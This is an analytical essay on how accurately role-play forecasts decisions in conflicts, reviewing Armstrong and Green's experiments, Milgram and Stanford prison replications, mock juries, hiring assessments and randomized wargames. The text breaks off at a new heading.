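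Armstrong and Green wrote the lists of possible decisions for six of the eight conflicts after the outcomes were known. Someone who knows the outcome may describe the real decision more clearly than the others, or leave out an alternative that seemed likely at the time. All the forecasters had the same list for each conflict, which makes the comparison between methods fairer. But role-players also used the list to focus their arguments, so it may have affected them differently from the other forecasters.

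The two conflicts with lists of options written beforehand were the football dispute and the nurses' strike. Since the football score is doubtful, the nurses' strike is the better evidence. Role-play was right 82% of the time there, compared with 64% for unaided judgement and 50% for game theorists. But one of Green's raters called the "correct" option vague, and most raters thought it did not fully match the real settlement. Vague options are easier to get right, although this helps every method.

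### Did the game theorists get a fair test?

Green wrote to 558 game theorists, but only 21 completed any forecasts. Of the 90 who gave a reason for refusing, 72 said they were too busy. The other 18 thought their speciality or game theory in general did not suit the problems, or the briefings contained too little information. One explained that the aim of the work was "not to predict what shall happen here" but to help a player act in their own interests.

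The low response rate matters less here than it would in a survey of what game theorists believe, because people who expect to do well are more likely to volunteer, and the volunteers knew that Green would publish their names. Armstrong argues that this gave the game theorists an advantage over students, many of whom took part during a class. But the volunteers may also have been the people with the most spare time, and nobody knows how those who didn't take part would have done.

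A more serious objection is that the game theorists may not have used game theory. A formal analysis would list each party's options, estimate how much each party values every outcome, and work out which choices neither side would want to change. Green found no evidence that any of the game theorists built such a model. In the first study, they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Green had five economics students read the game theorists' descriptions of their methods and rate from 0 to 10 how far each one had applied game theory. The average rating was 2.2.

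Forecasts whose descriptions showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest, but a difference of this size could easily be luck. Forecasters who had more years of experience or spent longer on the task did no better. Green replied that a manager who consults a game theorist wants to know how good the advice is, however the expert reaches it. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it means the results show only that briefly consulting a game theorist helped little. The experiment did not test how well a formal model would have done, as Green accepted in 2005 when he proposed a study that would require one.

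The *International Journal of Forecasting* published Green's 2002 study with several commentaries. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post, summarises two of them. Bolton objected to how Green had tested game theory and argued that designing a role-play itself requires knowledge of game theory. The second point is doubtful for these experiments, because Armstrong and Green wrote their briefings from news reports, a television documentary and interviews, and Green neither sought nor avoided conflicts that resembled standard game-theory models.

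Wright agreed that game theory has limited value for forecasting one-off conflicts. He suggested that people have relevant experience of disputes but may not recognise this until they are immersed in a role-play. He also proposed stopping role-plays shortly before the end and asking the players to predict both how their own session would finish and what the real parties did. This could show whether players learn something during a session that the final decision does not reflect.

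Erev and colleagues, and separately Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might do better on some types of conflict than on others. In response, Green looked up the types that game theorists had tried to predict, such as disputes over a shared resource and contests with a new competitor, and chose the three new conflicts to match. Game theorists' average accuracy rose from 26% on the earlier five conflicts to 39% on the new three. But it ranged from 75% on the Euphrates dispute to 0% on the telephone takeover, with only seven or eight forecasts for each conflict. Role-play averaged 63% on the same three, so the critics may have been right that the type of conflict matters, but role-play was still more accurate.

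Green (2002) replied to the commentaries in *Embroiled in a conflict*, maintaining that none of the concerns raised threatened the preference for role-play. He also argued that if game theory cannot forecast, its other uses may rest on weak foundations, and said that a replication by game theory's supporters would be valuable.

### One small group of researchers

Almost all of this evidence comes from Armstrong, Green and their collaborators. Armstrong supplied the role-play results for four of the six conflicts in Green's first study. With the journal editor's permission, he also told Green that the paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong expected reviewers to reject the paper for challenging established beliefs. He then wrote one of the commentaries on it. The study therefore received a less independent review than usual, though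 this does not make its results wrong.

Experimenters who know the right answer can also influence players without meaning to. To guard against this, Armstrong and Hutcherson used an administrator who knew neither the real outcomes nor what the researchers hoped to find. Under this administrator, role-play was right in two of ten forecasts in the Dutch artists' case, compared with two of four in the original study. Two in ten is barely better than chance, although none of the 13 pairs using unaided judgement was right. The same administrator ran about 90% of the sessions on the journal negotiation, where role-play's advantage was much clearer.

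Green published the procedures and put the briefings online, so other researchers can repeat the experiments. But in 2005 he knew of no research, apart from Armstrong's and his own, that had compared how accurately reasonable alternative methods forecast decisions in conflicts.

Neither Armstrong nor Green tested role-play against forecasters selected for a strong record of accuracy, or against AI forecasters. A fair test of an AI system would now need conflicts that are still unresolved, because the briefings and answers for the original conflicts have been public for years and could be in its training data.

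## Which part of role-play improves the forecast

Unlike the pairs using unaided judgement, the role-players in the Philco sessions took one side, faced people who wanted something different, and made a decision instead of predicting one. Any of these differences might explain why their forecasts were better. Armstrong, Green and a few other researchers have tested some of the possible explanations separately.

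### Knowing and imagining the roles

To test whether the information in the role descriptions explained role-play's advantage, Armstrong gave the descriptions to 48 pairs of people who were forecasting the Philco plan and the Dutch artists' sit-in without acting them out. Each pair discussed the case from the decision-makers' point of view and then predicted the outcome. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of pairs who had not seen the roles. Armstrong concluded that role-play's advantage in these two cases came from the interaction between the parties. The test shows that the information was not enough, but these pairs also lacked other things that the role-players had, such as a side of their own to argue for.

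Taking a side changes how people interpret the same facts. Green describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which half the participants played the complainant's lawyer in a legal dispute and half played the defendant's. Both groups read the same material, but they interpreted it in their own side's favour and gave different estimates of a fair judgement. An outsider who reads both roles without taking a side may therefore underestimate how far apart the two sides will be at the start.

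Role thinking, in which people imagine themselves in another party's position and predict its decision, also helps very little. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested it on nine conflicts with 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 novices, who were second-year students. The naval students were right in 31% of their forecasts and the novices in 33%, compared with 28% for picking at random. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. Only 27 naval students took part, but their score would have to be off by almost 30 percentage points to match that of the groups who acted out the conflicts.

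Epley and colleagues got a similar result in 25 experiments in which 2,816 Americans and Israelis predicted other people's thoughts, feelings and preferences. According to *A matter of perspective*, an article from the accountancy body ACCA, imagining the other person's perspective never made the predictions more accurate and seemed to make them less so. Someone who starts with a wrong idea of the other side may just elaborate on it. In a role-play, a live opponent can correct the mistake by turning down an offer the player expected them to accept.

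### Experts and similar past cases

Experts who only read the briefings did little better than novices, so knowing more about conflicts does not seem to help unaided forecasters much. Experts did improve when they had to write down the past cases they were drawing on. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts to describe as many similar conflicts as they could, rate each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and choose the option from a list that was closest to how it had ended. The researchers then used the option chosen for the highest-rated case as the forecast. For example, one expert compared the telephone takeover with a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The expert matched the bank takeover to a sale at about the price already on offer, so that became the forecast.

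Experts using this method were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgement. The 46% is close to the 45% in Green's thesis. Experts who could think of two or more similar cases were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who could think of only one. When experts listed at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest, they were right 60% of the time, about as often as students acting out the conflicts. But only 23 forecasts met both conditions, and Green and Armstrong divided the data in several ways, so the 60% may be partly luck. Long experience in conflict management did not help. Experts with at least five years of it reduced the error rate by 21% compared with guessing, and those with less reduced it by 26%.

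After listing their cases, the experts also made their own forecasts, 22 of which contradicted those cases. They were right 25% of the time, whereas the researchers' rule, applied to the same lists, was right 45% of the time. Unaided judgement may therefore fail partly because people set aside what they know about how similar disputes ended. Role-play guards against this too, because the administrator records the players' decision whether or not it looks sensible.

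Experts who discussed their similar cases with other people had far more experience than those who worked alone, but their forecasts were no more accurate (42% correct, against 44%). If group discussion is what makes role-play accurate, it must be discussion between people who are playing roles.

### Casting the players

Expertise might still help the players, even if it does not help forecasters. In one session of the steel-plant role-play, Green asked "natural leaders" and people good at quantitative analysis to come forward. He made the leaders chairmen and the analysts finance directors or chief planners. Five of these eight groups reached the real decision, compared with five of the nine groups in which he assigned all the roles at random. Unlike the nine, the eight groups were paid and recruited from mathematics and computer science lectures.

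For the nurses' strike, Green recruited ten people with relevant experience, including union negotiators and professional mediators, and split them into two groups. Both groups negotiated for an hour and a half without agreeing, while the student groups typically finished within an hour. When Green asked what would have happened if they had continued, both experienced groups named the real decision, as had 16 of the 20 student groups. At that success rate, two student groups would both be right 64% of the time, so this result is very weak evidence that casting experienced people improves the forecast.

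Armstrong cites a 1977 review of political role-playing in which Mandel also concluded that experts and novices produced similar results. Careful casting may still give a modest improvement that these small samples could not detect. But role-play does not depend on players who closely resemble the real parties, since most of Green's successful groups were made up of students.

### The Panalba boards

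The Panalba case shows how differently people can behave inside and outside a role. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, Armstrong (1977) described the case to 71 people in a questionnaire. Of these, 97% called Upjohn's decision to fight the ban socially irresponsible, and 2% said that as chairman they would have made the same decision. Yet 79% of the first 57 role-playing boards made that decision, and none withdrew the drug.

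Brief and colleagues tested an intermediate condition in 1991, according to Armstrong's later review. They asked 44 people to play a board member who could not attend a meeting and had to send in a vote. Of these, 39% voted to withdraw the drug. When participants met and played the board together, no board withdrew it.

Majority voting can't easily explain this difference. If each of seven board members had an independent 39% chance of favouring withdrawal, at least four would favour it on about 27% of boards. Armstrong eventually ran 83 boards, so about 22 would have had a majority for withdrawal, but none did. The comparison is rough because Armstrong's players were different people, but something about meeting as a board seems to have turned players against withdrawal.

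The players' role cards may be part of the reason. *The Case of the Detrimental Drug* (Armstrong, 1980) reprints them. The vice chairman had been president when Upjohn launched Panalba and still thought it a good product. The president had a lawyer's suggestion to block the regulator in court and a lobbyist's suggestion to use political pressure. A third member was a doctor who had prescribed the drug for years and seen nothing wrong with it. No player had the role of speaking for patients. Board members therefore heard arguments for fighting the ban that someone voting alone might never have considered.

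Armstrong also changed the roles. He told 57 boards that their duty was to consider everyone with a stake in the company, and gave 59 others separate representatives for customers, employees, suppliers and the local community. Both groups also received estimates of the harm to customers. Only 22% of these 116 boards fought the ban, and 21% withdrew the drug. The estimates had no such effect on boards with the ordinary roles. This is good evidence that the content of the roles matters, because all the boards were the same size and had the same facts about the drug.

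Players also predicted their own behaviour poorly. Before the role-play, 76% of 268 participants said that as managers they would consider all of the company's interest groups, and 21% said they would put shareholders first. Afterwards, players on the ordinary boards rated their own conduct as closer to putting shareholders first than their stated principles had been. This may help explain why role thinking fails. People who imagine themselves on the board may report principles that they would depart from in a meeting.

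The players may have matched Upjohn's decision without sharing the company's reasons. In a reply printed with Armstrong's 1980 article, Upjohn said that the regulator had been wrong, that about 30 countries approved the drug, and that it would fight the ban again. This account may be self-serving, but Armstrong's briefing gave the players a scientific case against Panalba that looked overwhelming. If Upjohn's directors sincerely believed in the drug, the players made the same decision for partly different reasons, and they might have been wrong about a similar company whose directors had lost faith in their product.

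### Playing oneself or the person portrayed

Armstrong told his Panalba players to act as they themselves would in the position described. Green told his players to adopt their roles and stay in character, which leaves more room for imitating somebody else. This difference could affect the forecasts.

Kipper and Har‐Even (1984), in *Role‐playing techniques*, compared two ways of role-playing in an experiment where 25 people acted as teachers and gave electric shocks to a learner. Some acted spontaneously, as themselves, while others pretended to be another person. Those acting as themselves were more reluctant to give shocks and took personal responsibility for what they did. Those imitating someone else concentrated on the task.

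The experiment shows that the instruction can change behaviour, but not which instruction gives better forecasts, because the participants were not re-enacting a real decision. The better instruction may also vary between conflicts. A minister who will be held responsible for any deaths may hesitate, as the people acting as themselves did, while an official carrying out someone else's policy may feel less responsible, like the people imitating another person.

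To settle the question, researchers would need to run the same conflicts under both instructions and compare the results with the real decisions. Until someone does this, Armstrong advises forecasters who try both instructions and get different answers to be less confident in the result.

### Telling the explanations apart

Armstrong attributes role-play's accuracy mainly to the exchange of moves. To forecast a negotiation, an outsider has to predict one side's offer, the other side's reply, the response to that reply, and so on. If there are four steps and the forecaster has a 75% chance of getting each right, the chance of getting all four right is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Role-players do not have to predict this sequence, because they produce it by reacting to each other.

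This fits the poor results from role thinking and from the 48 pairs who read the roles, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Panalba boards had no opponent, yet role-play was far more accurate than unaided judgement. The steel-plant case also took place inside a single company. Members of a board or committee respond to one another, so some exchange may still be necessary, but it need not be with an opponent.

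The pressure of the role has better experimental support, since changing the roles changed what the Panalba boards did. But those experiments show that roles affect decisions, not that they make forecasts more accurate. A badly written role would presumably push players just as hard towards the wrong answer. The evidence that deciding as a group matters comes mainly from Brief and colleagues, and the role cards may explain some of the effect they found.

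Armstrong also argues that role-play is accurate because it is realistic. If this means realistic surroundings, they seem to matter little. Green's players had only name badges and some spare rooms, and a comparison of elaborate and simple role-plays of doctors seeing patients found few differences. If realism also includes roles, opponents and group decisions, it combines all the other explanations. People could also easily call a method realistic after learning that it was accurate, so a fair test would have them rate each method's realism before anyone knew how accurate it was.

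Researchers could separate most of these explanations by adding one ingredient at a time. For the Philco plan, the versions might be:

| Version | What it adds |
|---|---|
| One person reads both roles and predicts the supermarket's decision | Nothing (the baseline) |
| One person plays a supermarket manager and decides alone | The pressure of a role |
| Two people play the managers and decide together | A group decision |
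| The two managers exchange written offers with two people playing Philco | An exchange of moves |
| All four meet at a table | A more realistic setting |

If accuracy jumped when the managers began to exchange offers, that would support Armstrong's main explanation. If most of the improvement had already appeared when one person played a manager alone, forecasters could do without groups.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If one version were right 45% of the time and the next 60%, researchers would need about 170 sessions of each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck. Green's role-plays of eight conflicts produced only 105 forecasts in total.

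## Role-play compared with real behaviour in laboratories, juries and hiring

Armstrong, Green and their collaborators ran nearly all the experiments on real conflicts, which covered only a handful of disputes. Other researchers have compared what people do in a role with what they do when they believe the situation is real. Most were not trying to forecast anything, but their results bear on how well acted behaviour can substitute for real behaviour.

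### A replacement for deceiving people

Social psychologists in the 1960s routinely misled the people they studied. An experimenter might introduce a study of obedience as a study of memory, or pretend that a machine gave electric shocks. Critics objected that people cannot properly consent to an experiment that has been falsely described to them, and worried that participants would eventually stop believing psychologists. Kelman (1967), in *Human use of human subjects*, suggested role-play as an alternative. The experimenter would explain the whole procedure, including any tricks, and ask people to behave as if the situation were real.

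One objection to role-play is that people show what they think they would do, which may differ from what they would really do. In 1969 the psychologist Jonathan Freedman compared the method to a return to "prescientific days when intuition and consensus took the place of data". Geller (1975), in *A Role-Playing Simulation of Obedience*, replied that the criticism mainly applied to studies in which a class hears about an experiment and guesses the result. Such guessing is close to role thinking, which also did badly in Green and Armstrong's tests. Geller thought that acting the experiment out with other people in the room might work better.

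### Acting out Milgram's obedience experiment

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment was a hard test for role-play because its result surprised almost everyone. An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" an electric shock after every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps of 15 to 450. The learner, an actor who received no real shocks, began demanding to be let out at 150 volts and fell silent after 330. Whenever the participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. In the version that researchers usually cite, 65% of participants continued to 450 volts, while psychology students had predicted that about 1% would.

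In 1972 Don Mixon had people who knew there were no shocks act out Milgram's obedience experiment. Armstrong reports that 80% of Mixon's 30 players went to 450 volts, 15 percentage points more than in the original. The students' predictions were off by 64 points. The players' average maximum shock was 421 volts, compared with 405 in the original.

The match is less exact than these averages suggest. According to Geller, Mixon ran groups of ten, and full obedience ranged from 40% among graduate students who knew Milgram's work to 100% among women with a female experimenter. In the group most like Milgram's, with male players and a male experimenter, six of ten obeyed. That is close to Milgram's 65%, but with only ten players, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

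The students' 1% may also be a poor benchmark for prediction without acting. Mixon read partial descriptions of the experiment to other people and asked them what happened next. He could get them to predict obedience rates anywhere from zero to 90% by changing the description. The students may have failed because their description left out whatever made the real participants continue. But Mixon knew the real result when he wrote his descriptions, and a forecaster who did not know it would have had no way to tell which description to trust.

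Geller ran a more demanding test with Milgram's original equipment and Milgram as his supervisor. He argued that a good simulation should reproduce the differences between versions of an experiment, not just a single percentage, so he had men act out three versions. In the first, the experimenter stayed in the room. In the second, he left and gave his orders by telephone. In the third, the learner agreed to take part only if he could stop when he wanted. Two judges watched videotapes and rated each player's involvement based on his voice, gestures and how seriously he took the procedure.

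| Version | Milgram's participants | All of Geller's players | Most involved third | Least involved third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 65% | 52% | 50% | 70% |
| Orders by telephone | 22.5% | 33% | 22% | 56% |
| Learner may stop when he wants | 40% | 50% | 40% | 70% |

The figures are the percentages who went to 450 volts. Obedience rates in Geller's role-play followed the same order across the three versions as in Milgram's study, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates was much smaller. Moving the experimenter out of the room cut obedience by 42.5 percentage points in Milgram's study and by about 18 in the role-play. The drop in the role-play could be due to chance, because each version had only about 30 players.

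The most involved players came very close to Milgram's results in two of the three versions. Involvement mattered most in the telephone version, as Geller had predicted. But each third contained only nine or ten people, so one person changes a percentage by at least ten points. In the first version, only 30% of the moderately involved players obeyed, a lower share than in either of the other groups, and Geller could not readily explain this. The judges may also have rated players who refused as more involved because refusing looks more emotional. Geller checked the ratings for the first three minutes, before the judges could know who would refuse, and found that the players who later refused already scored higher.

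The least involved players obeyed the most, which suggests that a role-play can produce roughly the right percentage for the wrong reason. A player who remembers that the shocks are fake has no reason to stop, whereas a participant who believes in them has to choose between hurting someone and defying the experimenter. After the session, 47.5% of Geller's obedient players said they would not have responded in the same way at all if they had believed in the shocks. Their answers are not conclusive, because people predict their own obedience badly, but they show why a matching percentage is not enough. Movahedi (1977), in *Role Playing: An Alternative to What?*, asked how Mixon could know that his six obedient men were obeying an order and not just playing the part of an actor. Mixon did not claim that his results were equivalent to Milgram's.

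Milgram also obtained results other than 65% when he varied the experiment. Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions*, a textbook table, lists 47.5% when he moved the experiment to an office building in Bridgeport, Connecticut, 40% when the learner sat in the same room, and 92.5% when the participant did not have to give the shock himself. A role-play of a slightly different version may therefore produce a figure other than 65% and still be accurate for that version.

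The real rate may also change over time. Jerry Burger later repeated the first part of the experiment, still deceiving participants but stopping them once they tried to go past 150 volts. Medical Xpress (2008) reports that 70% tried to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's study. Of those who continued in Milgram's study, 79% went to 450 volts. If the same share of those who tried to continue in Burger's study had done so, about 55% of all his participants would have reached 450 volts.

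### Did six of seven studies match?

Armstrong found seven studies in which people acted out a classic psychology experiment, and counted six as giving similar results. Geller describes five of those six in more detail, and his accounts support a less favourable count:

- Mixon's players and those of O'Leary and colleagues obeyed at rates close to Milgram's. In the study by O'Leary and colleagues, 70% went to 450 volts, though they had read that nobody was receiving shocks.
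- Willis and Willis reproduced an obvious result, that people conform more to a partner who seems competent. They did not reproduce a subtler one about when this effect is strongest.
- Horowitz and Rothschild matched the original only with players who knew that they would be deceived but not how. Players who knew the whole procedure behaved differently.
- Greenberg tried to reproduce a finding that anxious people want company. The players did not respond to the attempt to make them anxious. The expected pattern appeared only when Greenberg sorted them by how anxious they said they had been.

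That makes two fairly clear matches and three partial ones. Geller's dissertation does not cover the sixth study, by Houston and Holmes, which appeared in 1975, the same year as the dissertation. Geller also mentions studies outside Armstrong's seven. In one, Simons and Piliavin tried and failed to reproduce experiments on whether people blame victims for their misfortunes. According to Geller, Simons and Piliavin attributed the failure to problems in the original experiments.

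The one failure Armstrong cited was a 1974 study by Holmes and Bennett, in which role-players reported anxiety as deceived participants did, but did not show the physical signs of it. Apparently people can say what a frightened person would say but can't make their bodies react on request. This matters for any forecast that depends on fear or exhaustion, because a player can say that a minister is afraid of war without making the decisions a frightened minister would make.

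The obedience studies suggest that the line between role-play and real behaviour is not quite so sharp. Some of Mixon's players trembled, gasped or laughed nervously, although the shock machine was a paper diagram and Mixon read out the screams. Geller used realistic equipment and recorded screams, and some of his players began to doubt what he had told them. In the version with the experimenter in the room, 90% thought beforehand that the shocks were fake, but only 73% said they had thought so during the session. This may have made the role-play more accurate, but it also brought back some of the stress that role-play was supposed to avoid.

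### The Stanford prison study

In 1971, in the best-known role-play in psychology, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues had young men play guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. The guards humiliated the prisoners, several of whom had to leave because of distress. Zimbardo stopped the study after six days instead of the planned fourteen. Many people took the study as proof that ordinary people become cruel when given a guard's role. Armstrong cites it as evidence that role-play can be realistic.

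In 1975 Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi offered another explanation for the guards' behaviour in the Stanford prison experiment. They described the set-up to students who had not taken part, and most of them worked out what the experimenters expected and predicted that the guards would be hostile. The guards could have made the same guess and acted on it. Their distress and anger could still have been genuine, because actors can become upset while following a script.

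*Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), by the French researcher Thibault Le Texier, used the study's archives and interviews with participants to show that the organisers had told the guards a good deal about how to treat the prisoners. In one recorded conversation, the student playing the warden pressed a reluctant guard to be tougher. Zimbardo, who was supposed to observe the guards, was also their boss, because he played the prison's superintendent. He rejected the criticism and argued that nobody had told the guards to commit the worst abuses. That may be true, but if the organisers asked for toughness, the study cannot show that the role alone produced it.

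In 2002 Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran another mock prison, this time for the BBC, and did not tell the guards to be harsh. The guards were uneasy about using their power, and the prisoners eventually overthrew them. The participants knew they would be on television, and the two studies differed in many other ways. Still, the result makes it harder to believe that giving people the role of guard is enough to make them harsh.

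Anyone who writes a briefing for a role-play or wargame can make the same mistake. Suppose the organiser of the Tern Bank game describes Belmar's admiral as "determined to show strength", and eight of ten sessions end with warships at the Bank. The organiser may report that Belmar is likely to escalate, when the result mostly reflects an assumption in the briefing. Running some sessions without that phrase would show how much the result depends on it.

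It also helps to ask players afterwards what they thought the organiser wanted. When Geller asked, 38% of the obedient players and the same share of the defiant ones said they had thought he expected them to keep giving shocks, so guesses about his wishes do not explain why some obeyed and others refused. But a realistic performance does not rule out that players are acting on such guesses. Armstrong mentions a 1968 study in which observers could not tell hypnotised people from people pretending to be hypnotised.

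### Mock juries

Researchers usually have to study juries through role-play, with volunteers acting as jurors. After a team recorded several real juries' deliberations in an American federal court in 1955, protests led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room, according to *Jury Decision Making*, a review of the research. The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* notes that the trials in role-play studies are generally fictional and much shorter than real ones.

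Kerr, Nerenz and Herrick (1979), in *Role Playing and the Study of Jury Behavior*, tested whether mock jurors behave differently because they know their verdict will have no effect. They told some students to act as jurors and led others to believe they were deciding a real disciplinary case at the university. The two groups did not differ significantly in their individual opinions, group verdicts, recommended punishments or time spent deliberating.

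Armstrong also reports that about half of the study's 117 mock jurors thought the defendant guilty before they deliberated, but none of their six-person juries convicted. Among the juries that believed the case was real, one in 12 convicted. Initial majority opinion can't easily explain the lack of convictions among the mock juries. If each juror has an independent 50% chance of favouring guilt, at least four of six will favour it on 34% of juries, and the chance that none of about 19 juries would have such a majority is roughly 1 in 3,000. Something in the deliberation moved jurors towards acquittal, much as meeting as a board moved the Panalba players away from withdrawing the drug. A forecaster who had only surveyed the jurors individually would have predicted far too many convictions.

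The group verdicts are a weak test of whether role-play matches belief because convictions were so rare. If the true conviction rate for mock juries were one in 12, 19 juries would still have about a 19% chance of producing no convictions. The individual opinions are better evidence because half the jurors were on each side, so a difference would have been easier to see.

In *Guilty or Not Guilty?*, Wilson and Donnerstein (1977) did find a difference. In all three of their experiments, people who believed that their judgement would decide what happened to the defendant were more likely to say "guilty". The defendant's character influenced guilt judgements only among people who knew the case was hypothetical. In the third experiment, people who thought the consequences were real remembered more of the evidence. A lawyer who relied on a mock jury might therefore overestimate the chance of acquittal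 and the value of making the client likeable. It is not clear why these results differ from those of Kerr and colleagues.

The choice of volunteers seems to matter less. *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations* (Bornstein, 1999) reviewed 26 studies and found that students and other adults reached different verdicts in only five. When they differed, the students were usually more lenient. This fits Green's finding that students can forecast conflicts without resembling the real parties. But all 26 studies compared one group of mock jurors with another, and both groups could agree yet differ from a real jury. Bornstein found surprisingly little research that tested validity directly.

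A real trial would be a better test, and the mock jury's prediction should be compared with a higher standard than chance. In the 1950s, researchers asked judges what verdict they would have given in cases that juries had decided. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials, so a mock jury that predicted real verdicts 70% of the time would be less useful than asking the judge, if the judge were free to answer. Law firms have used mock juries for decades, but Armstrong found no evaluation of their accuracy. Their accuracy still matters for policy, because governments use jury research when they consider changing the law. Ross (2024), in *Mock juries, real trials*, observes that some of the most prominent recent research programmes have reached opposite conclusions.

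### Role-play in hiring

Employers can check their predictions more easily, because they find out how the people they assessed perform. In 1982 Walter Borman studied 57 soldiers who were entering a US Army school for recruiters. Sixteen experienced recruiters assessed them using several methods, and Borman compared the assessments with how well the soldiers did in training. Armstrong gives the average correlations, on which 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one:

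| Method | Average correlation with success in training |
|---|---|
| First impressions | .02 |
| Tests designed to predict success in recruiting | .09 |
| Structured interviews | .11 |
| Five role-play exercises | .27 |

A correlation of .27 is useful but modest. If the Army had picked the half of the soldiers with the best role-play scores, about 59% of those picked would have finished in the top half of the class. Picking by interview would have given about 54%, and picking at random 50%. With only 57 soldiers, the difference between role-play and interviews could be due to chance.

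Later research does not support the idea that role-play generally predicts success better than interviews do. Many employers use assessment centres, where candidates spend a day or more on role-plays, group discussions and written tasks while trained assessors watch. In 1987 Barbara Gaugler and colleagues combined the results of 50 studies and estimated an average correlation of .37 between assessment-centre ratings and later success. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues revised the estimates for many hiring methods and put the correlation at .29 for assessment centres and .42 for structured interviews, the reverse of Borman's order. The comparison is rough, because these estimates include statistical corrections that Borman's figures lack and assessment centres contain more than role-play, but the estimates come from far more people than Borman's 57.

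In two smaller studies, role-play added useful information to the methods already in use. Randall, Cooke and Smith had newly hired life-insurance agents act out parts of the job. They used results from 36 agents to build a formula for predicting who would still be employed after six months, then tested it on 24 others. It correctly classified 11 of the 14 who left and eight of the ten who stayed, or 79% overall. Predicting that everyone would leave would have been right 58% of the time. The company had already screened all 24 before hiring them, so the role-play provided information that the screening had missed. Tamblyn and colleagues had trainee doctors interview actors who were playing patients. The trainees' performance in these interviews helped to predict how satisfied real patients would be, while ratings by teachers and by the trainees themselves did not.

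All these people were playing themselves in a job they already had or were about to start. The results show that people's behaviour in an exercise predicts, to some extent, how they behave at work. They provide much less evidence about whether a student playing a general will do what the general does.

### Re-enacting political events

In 1967 the political scientists Charles and Margaret Hermann published an attempt to simulate the outbreak of the First World War. They gave high-school students a version of the situation in the summer of 1914, with the countries disguised, and tried to choose players whose personalities resembled those of the real leaders. They ran the simulation twice, and neither run had reached general war when it ended.

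Two runs are too few to show that the simulation was wrong. If the crisis of 1914 had a 50% chance of ending in war, two runs of an accurate simulation would both end without war a quarter of the time. Two runs that ended in war would have been weak evidence that the simulation was accurate, because the organisers knew how the crisis had ended when they decided what to tell the players. Historians still disagree about how likely the war was, so there would be no agreed probability to compare the results with even after a hundred runs.

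The mock conventions at Washington and Lee University avoid some of these problems, because the students chose a presidential candidate before the real party did. The students did no better than opinion polls in the 12 contests that had both. Armstrong's totals imply that they were right in five of the six contests before regular polling began in 1936. Six contests are too few to establish a success rate, and a well-informed newspaper reader might have done as well. But the students' forecasts would have been more useful in those years, when party leaders had no poll to consult.

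## Wargames run as experiments

The Hermanns ran their simulation of 1914 only twice. Over the past decade, political scientists have begun to run the same wargame many times. They keep the scenario the same, randomly vary whether one feature is present, and compare what players do with and without it.

At the Tern Bank, for example, an organiser might want to know whether arming Arvia's patrol boats affects what Belmar does. The organiser runs 40 sessions and randomly chooses 20 in which the boats carry guns, leaving them unarmed in the rest. Suppose Belmar's players send warships in 14 of the sessions with guns and 6 of those without. If the guns made no difference, a gap this large, in either direction, would occur by chance in only about one in 40 such experiments. Hot-tempered players are equally likely to be in either group, so they probably don't explain the gap.

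A single large game can't provide this comparison, however senior its players are, and neither can a series of games in which everything changes from one to the next. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What War Games Tell Us*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, compared Naval War College games from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 experts and senior leaders. Although the adversary, the intensity of the crisis and the players varied, players used cyber operations in much the same way throughout, which suggests a robust habit. But if their behaviour had changed, Schneider could not have told which difference had caused it.

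In *Game of Drones* (2019), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg compares the experimental design to a drug trial and says it would ideally include hundreds of games. Few researchers can recruit enough officials for that, so they usually have to choose between running many games and using expert players.

### A cyber weapon against nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of an invented country whose neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

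The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon to use against them. For the remaining teams, either both sides had the weapon or neither did.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
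|---|---|---|
| Has the cyber weapon | 41% | 21% |
| Has the weapon and is vulnerable to one | 38% | 11% |
| Is vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In the game, no team that was only vulnerable used nuclear weapons, and many players on those teams said the vulnerability had made them more cautious. Many scholars had expected a vulnerable country to strike first, for fear of losing control of its own weapons. Judging from the percentages, only about nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If the cyber weapon had no effect, the chance that all nine would be in the half of teams that had it would be about 1 in 500. The gap between 21% and 11%, however, comes from about three teams and could easily be luck.

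In their written plans for the second scenario, 43 teams described attacks meant to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on a cyber attack, and 19 of those combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because players trusted their own cyber weapon more than they feared the neighbour's, although the game described the two almost identically.

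The small differences between the descriptions may have mattered. The handout stated as fact that the team's own weapon would probably work, but presented the neighbour's weapon as an intelligence report about what the neighbour believed, so players had some reason to trust the first description more. The wording can't explain everything, though, because just over 30% of teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway.

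The teams had no live opponent, and nobody ruled on the results of their plans. This made the sessions easy to compare and removed the umpires' guesses that had shaped the SIGMA games. But it also removed the exchange of moves between opponents, which Armstrong considers the main reason role-play forecasts well.

### The same question in a game and a survey

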